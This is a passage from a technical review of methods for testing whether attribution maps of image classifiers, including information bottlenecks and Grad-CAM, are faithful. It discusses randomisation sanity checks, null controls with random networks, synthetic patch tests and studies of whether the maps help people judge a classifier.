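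The bottleneck therefore passes, but a good deal of similarity remained after the first step. One likely reason is that the last layer comes after the bottleneck, so scrambling it leaves the activations there unchanged. Part of a bottleneck map may show only where activations are unusual, and that part would not change. The researchers did not retrain the readout bottleneck's second network after scrambling the classifier, so the result for that version means little, as they acknowledge.

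Yi and colleagues applied both tests to their maps of VGG19. As they randomised more layers, the maps became less like the originals, and by the end the information gain map showed no information from any pixel. After they retrained the network on random labels, no pixel supported the class "ostrich" in their example. They show these results on individual images and give no averages over a larger set.

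The definition nearly guarantees their success. Pointwise mutual information uses only the classifier's outputs, so if the output barely responds to the image, the scores must be near zero. For example, if a random network gives "ostrich" a probability of 0.00101 with a patch and 0.00100 without it, the patch scores 0.014 bits. Reporting the score in bits shows how small it is. Adebayo and colleagues and Schulz and colleagues both rescaled every map to a standard range before comparing, which can make 0.014 bits look as bright as 6 bits.

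### Why passing is not enough

A method that returned new random numbers every time would also pass the weight test, since its map would always change. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that this is a practical problem. SSIM depends on how the two maps vary together, and its expected size is smallest when they are uncorrelated. A noisy method therefore gets a better score than a smooth one, even if both depend on the network equally. The paper uses this to explain why some gradient-based methods with very noisy maps had the best results, and concludes that the test cannot rank methods.

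The same applies to the bottleneck. Its maps are much smoother, but its random noise still makes two runs on the same network differ slightly. A simple control would be to run the method twice on the unmodified network and subtract the difference between those two maps from the effect of scrambling.

MI-CAM's map changes when the network's weights are randomised, even though it is the same for every class. A faithful map must depend on the network, but a map that does can still be unfaithful, because it may depend on the wrong part of the network or in the wrong way.

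Even a failure may not be conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains one object, a network with random weights may respond to that object's edges, and a trained network may rely on the same edges. Their maps would then look alike even if both were accurate. The paper instead uses pictures with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good map should highlight whichever object determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both did this, and their maps for the trained networks differed visibly from those for a random network.

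This only partly defends guided backpropagation. It shows that the method can find the relevant object when the task requires a choice, but not that its maps of ordinary photographs depend on what the network has learned.

### A dead salmon as a control

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance.

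*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks need the same kind of control. It demonstrates this by running 300 film reviews through a language model with random weights. Several of the model's internal signals correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on those signals predicted this better than chance. Without the control, a researcher might have concluded that the model understood sentiment.

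The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a null hypothesis, here a network that lacks the mechanism in question. One runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on several randomised copies, then checks whether the trained network's result stands out. With B copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05.

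Suppose an object covers 25% of a photograph and gets 60% of the attribution, while 20 randomised networks give it between 35% and 58%, with an average of 48%. The trained network beats all of them, so p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048, but of the 35 percentage points above the object's share of the area, 23 also appear, on average, without any learning. This comparison tests whether the conclusion someone drew from the map would still have followed if the network had been randomised. That is usually more useful to know than whether the map changed, which is what Adebayo and colleagues tested.

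Besides randomising the whole network, one can randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained network as a control. Each isolates a different contribution, and most take little compute. Information bottlenecks need about a hundred runs per image, so testing them on 20 randomised networks would take about two thousand runs per image. Testing maps of pointwise mutual information this way would take far more compute.

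*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. It regards non-identifiability as the deeper problem, meaning that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. For example, in the photograph with two dogs, either dog is enough for the classification. A random network would not produce a bottleneck map that reliably marks one dog, but comparing the map with a random network's can't show that a map marking the other dog would have been just as good. The paper recommends reporting all the equally good explanations, or asking further questions that separate them, such as what happens when both dogs disappear.

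### Patches with a known effect

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, use the network itself to create images with a partly known answer. They start with an image of random noise and adjust the pixels inside a small patch until the patch raises the score of a chosen class. The network's weights stay fixed. Extra conditions during this search give the patch the desired role, and the researchers then check whether each attribution method recognises it. There are four experiments:

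- Null feature: one patch raises the score of class A. A second patch raises class B but leaves the score of A unchanged, whether or not the first patch is present. A map for A should ignore the second patch.
- Class sensitivity with two patches: each patch raises its own class and leaves the other class's score alone. The highlighted patch should change when one switches from the map for A to the map for B.
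- Class sensitivity with one patch: the only patch raises A and has no effect on B. A map for B should not highlight it.
- Saturation: two patches each produce the same score alone as they do together. The researchers want the attribution to go to both.

The paper describes the null-feature score as the irrelevant patch's share of the total attribution. However, the score reaches 1.03, and methods that treat both patches alike score about 1, so it appears to be the attribution on the irrelevant patch divided by the attribution on the relevant one.

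For two patches, the class-sensitivity score adds up the smaller of the two maps' values at every pixel in the patches, then divides by what each map assigns to its own patch. If each map gives 0.8 to the right patch and 0.2 to the wrong one, and the values are spread evenly, the score is (0.2 + 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.25. Identical maps would score 1. The last two experiments use correlations across many images. The null-feature results are averages over 1,000 generated images:

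| Method | Null feature (lower is better) | One patch (lower is better) | Two patches (lower is better) | Saturation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 | 0.759 | 0.039 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.243 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.211 | 0.295 | 0.191 | −0.223 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | 0.845 | 0.469 | −0.571 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.212 |
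| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.979 | 0.555 | 0.703 |
| Plain gradient | 0.835 | 0.684 | 0.469 | 0.310 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.951 | 0.931 | −0.130 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 | 0.507 | 0.221 |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps differently, and FullGrad combines derivatives from all layers. The bottleneck did much better than most gradient-based methods on the first three measures. But Grad-CAM did better than the bottleneck on all four, with about a hundredth of the computation.

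Khakzar was also a joint first author of the InputIBA paper, so this is not a fully independent test of bottleneck methods. However, Khakzar and colleagues describe InputIBA without testing it. The bottleneck in the table is Schulz and colleagues' original, and the results do not strongly favor it. There are no results for pointwise mutual information, trained selectors, or the methods based on Sobol indices and HSIC.

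The bottleneck's good null-feature result has an alternative explanation. The irrelevant patch leaves A's score unchanged but raises B's, which lowers A's softmax probability. If both scores are 5 and no other class matters, A has a probability of 0.5. If hiding the second patch lowers B's score to 0, A's probability rises to 0.993. The bottleneck works with probabilities and tends to remove evidence for rival classes, so it may hide this patch because the patch lowers A's probability. Pointwise mutual information would give the patch −0.99 bits, which is correct for the probability but would count as a mistake if the test ignored signs.

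A patch can also be irrelevant as a whole even if parts of it are relevant. If its left half raises the score of A by 0.2 and its right half lowers it by 0.2, removing the patch leaves the score unchanged, but a pixel-level method would be right to mark both halves. This may have hurt the results of the gradient-based methods, especially those that discard signs.

With a single patch, every method except Grad-CAM and, to some extent, the bottleneck tended to highlight the patch for both classes. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that removal-based methods may highlight the only meaningful content in the image even when it belongs to another class. But the correlation is an imperfect measure of this. If a patch stands out from its surroundings by 3, 4 and 5 units in three maps for A, and by 4, 3 and 4 in the matching maps for B, the correlation is zero even though the patch is conspicuous in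 all six.

### Redundant patches in practice

The saturation experiment supports the prediction about the two dogs. When two patches were equally effective, extremal perturbation and the information bottleneck often gave most of the attribution to one of them. This is expected from a search for the smallest region that preserves the class, so it is more a property that users need to know about than a failure.

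The scores in the last column need even more careful interpretation than the others. Suppose a method splits its attribution 0.51 to 0.49 in one image and 0.49 to 0.51 in the next. The correlation is −1, the same as if it had given everything to the first patch in one image and everything to the second in the next. Grad-CAM++ scored nearly as low as extremal perturbation although it doesn't search for a smallest region, so a negative score alone does not prove that a method ignores one patch. Guided backpropagation had the highest score, but it also highlighted irrelevant patches. Khakzar and colleagues rightly warn that it may have marked both patches only because it marks everything.

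They also moved the bottleneck through the four main layers of a ResNet. The null-feature score was 0.315 in layer 1, 0.311 in layer 2, 0.201 in layer 3 and 0.211 in layer 4. They conclude too strongly that the method behaves properly only in the final layer, since layer 3 did slightly better here and clearly better with a single patch (0.158 against 0.295). The conclusion fits Grad-CAM++ better, because its null-feature score was above 0.8 in the first three layers and 0.453 in the last. For the bottleneck, the results are evidence against using early layers. The 28 by 28 grid that Schulz and colleagues recommend belongs to layer 2 in the usual numbering of ResNet, so that setting would probably do worse on this test than the one in the table.

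All of these images are artificial patches on noise, very different from the images the network was trained on. This gives the researchers control, but a method could behave differently on photographs. That concern applies particularly to the bottleneck, which takes the mean and spread of its noise from the activations of ordinary images.

### Grids of images that cannot influence each other

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) change the network's connections rather than the photographs. They build on an earlier test that puts four images of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measures what share of the positive attribution for a class falls in the cell containing that class. If that cell gets 6 units and the others get 2, 1 and 1, the score is 0.6. A uniform map scores 0.25.

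The earlier test assumes that the other three images don't contribute to the class, which can be false. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of the second dog affected the score for the first dog's breed, so attribution to the second dog was faithful, but the test counted it as an error.

In Rao and colleagues' version, DiFull, the convolutional layers process each image separately, and each image has its own classification head. The other three images then cannot influence an image's score, so any attribution to them is wrong. The grid also contains the same class twice, in opposite corners. This catches methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

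Grad-CAM made this mistake with a butterfly in the opposite corner. This can happen because Grad-CAM weights a whole feature map by its average derivative. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has the value 2 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 in the other two, and only the top-left cell affects the score, with a derivative of 0.4. The average derivative over the four cells is 0.1. Grad-CAM multiplies every cell by this weight, so both corners get 0.2. Khakzar and colleagues' patches did not reveal this flaw, perhaps because the two patches belonged to different classes and activated different feature maps.

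Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients explains the whole network down to the pixels, which is harder. Rao and colleagues also applied the methods to the same layer, and the differences between some of them nearly vanished. Smoothing the maps from integrated gradients improved their localisation considerably, though the effect depended on the network.

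This matters for bottlenecks because their developers have mostly compared a bottleneck in a fairly deep layer with gradient-based methods applied at the pixels. Some of the bottleneck's lead, both on localisation and in Khakzar and colleagues' experiments, may come from the choice of layer rather than from measuring information. A fair test would apply integrated gradients to the same activations.

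Rao and colleagues tested gradient-based, activation-based and perturbation-based methods, but no information-theoretic ones. We can predict how some of those would do. Changing a disconnected image cannot change the class score, so pointwise mutual information would give its patches exactly zero if each head's probabilities depended only on its own image. A bottleneck could cover the disconnected images with noise without reducing accuracy, so it should also score them near zero. MI-CAM would probably fail, because it ignores the class. Passing would be only a partial success, because a map that spread its attribution evenly over the correct image would get a perfect score.

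FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of computer-generated birds, has the known answer built into its images. Each species has its own combination of parts, such as beak, wings and feet. A researcher can render a bird again without one part, which leaves no grey patch in the image, and compare the part's attribution with the effect of removing it. The original experiments covered gradient-based methods, perturbation-based methods and networks built to be explainable, but not information bottlenecks or pointwise mutual information.

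### Blood cells and expert annotation

*Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few applied comparisons of bottleneck methods. The researchers trained networks to diagnose subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Each network takes many images of single white blood cells from one patient, gives each cell a weight, and combines the weighted cells into a diagnosis. The researchers then used Grad-CAM, LRP, Schulz and colleagues' bottleneck and InputIBA to find the important pixels within each cell. Two of them, Khakzar and Navab, also helped develop InputIBA.

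Sadafi and colleagues used two datasets, one with 106 patients and one with 242 blood smears containing 81,214 cells. A medical expert marked the relevant structures in a small number of cells from the second dataset. In the first two cells shown, all four methods highlighted the structures the expert had marked. In the other cells, the methods highlighted different regions and agreed with the expert only some of the time. The comparison is only visual, with no measure of how well each map matched the expert's annotations, so it doesn't establish which method agreed best.

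Agreement with an expert depends both on whether the map is faithful to the classifier and on whether the classifier uses the same features as the expert. If the network relied on the background, like the classifier that recognises cars by the road, a faithful map would disagree with the expert. An unfaithful map that always marked the middle of the picture would agree quite well, because the white blood cell is usually there. High agreement is therefore mainly evidence of plausibility. It is better evidence of faithfulness when there is already good reason to think that the network uses the expert's features, which is uncertain here because the networks were right only 65% and 68% of the time.

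The same problem affects the paper's most interesting claim. In one very dark cell, the bottleneck highlighted structure that the researchers say escapes the human eye. The highlighting may reflect something real that the network uses, or it may be an artefact, and comparing it with a human annotation cannot show which. Changing that structure and running the network again would be a better test.

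Sadafi and colleagues also ran removal tests, and the best method differed between datasets. On the first dataset, Grad-CAM did best both in the retraining test and on deletion and insertion. On the second, InputIBA and LRP did best on deletion and insertion, while removing the regions marked by the original bottleneck considerably reduced accuracy after retraining. They are inconsistent about LRP, listing it among the best methods in the retraining test but also describing it as similar to random. Their conclusion that no method is best everywhere seems fair.

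They tried the bottleneck in every convolutional layer of part of the network and kept the third because it gave "the best signal". If they judged the signal by eye, they had already selected the method for plausibility before they used the expert's annotation.

### Do maps help people judge a classifier?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, tested directly whether explanations help people judge a classifier's labels. They showed 320 people an image, the label that a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map, or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. A further group saw a map from a program that finds the most eye-catching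 object in a picture without using the classifier.

The images included correct and incorrect classifications, as well as adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool the network. These are the average accuracies:

| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
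| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, so people did about as well with a map that had no connection to the classifier as with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and the similar images significantly worsened people's performance. The maps often highlighted a large part of the dog without showing which detail mattered, and on adversarial images they tended to make people accept the wrong label.

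The results look better for maps when one leaves out the adversarial images and weights the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. A rule that accepted the network's label whenever its confidence was high enough was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with maps up to 88.8%. But the maps of eye-catching objects also improved on the network alone. Some of the benefit may therefore come from directing attention to the main object, which doesn't require a faithful map.

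Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether automatic scores predict a map's usefulness. They took 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset and compared how well each map located the object with how often people judged that image correctly. The correlations for Grad-CAM on ImageNet were between 0.15 and 0.22, depending on the score, which accounts for at most about 5% of the variation. The correlations for extremal perturbation on ImageNet, and for both methods on the dog photographs, were between −0.12 and 0.07.

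This is good evidence against using localisation scores as a stand-in for usefulness, including scores like the bounding-box ratio, on which the information bottleneck had its largest lead. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare deletion and insertion scores with people's performance, so whether those scores predict usefulness is still an open question.

Machine learning researchers did not do better with maps either. Five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for six who saw similar training images. The difference is in the same direction as in the larger study, but its size is very uncertain with so few people.

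Studies like these benefit from a comparison with a meaningless explanation. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) included random importance scores in a study with 796 participants, though its models predicted the price of Airbnb rentals and did not classify images. People saw explanations of two models and picked the one they thought was more accurate. They were right 54.8% of the time with random scores and 61.6% with SHAP. On the version of the data with more inputs, they were right 60.2% of the time with random scores, perhaps because they used the prediction errors also shown on the screen. Without this control, one might have credited the explanations with that result. SHAP gave 69.5% on the same data, so its explanations may have helped.

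Neither study included an information-theoretic method. The radiologists who ranked REAL-X's selections judged whether the regions were sufficient for a diagnosis, not whether they helped them catch a classifier's mistakes. Pointwise mutual information would be a good method to test for this second use, because it also shows evidence against the predicted class. In the photograph of the ox that VGG19 called a hartebeest, a person who saw that the face counted towards "ox" might have rejected the label. Testing this would require showing one group the full map, another only the positive scores, and a third a map that ignores the classifier.
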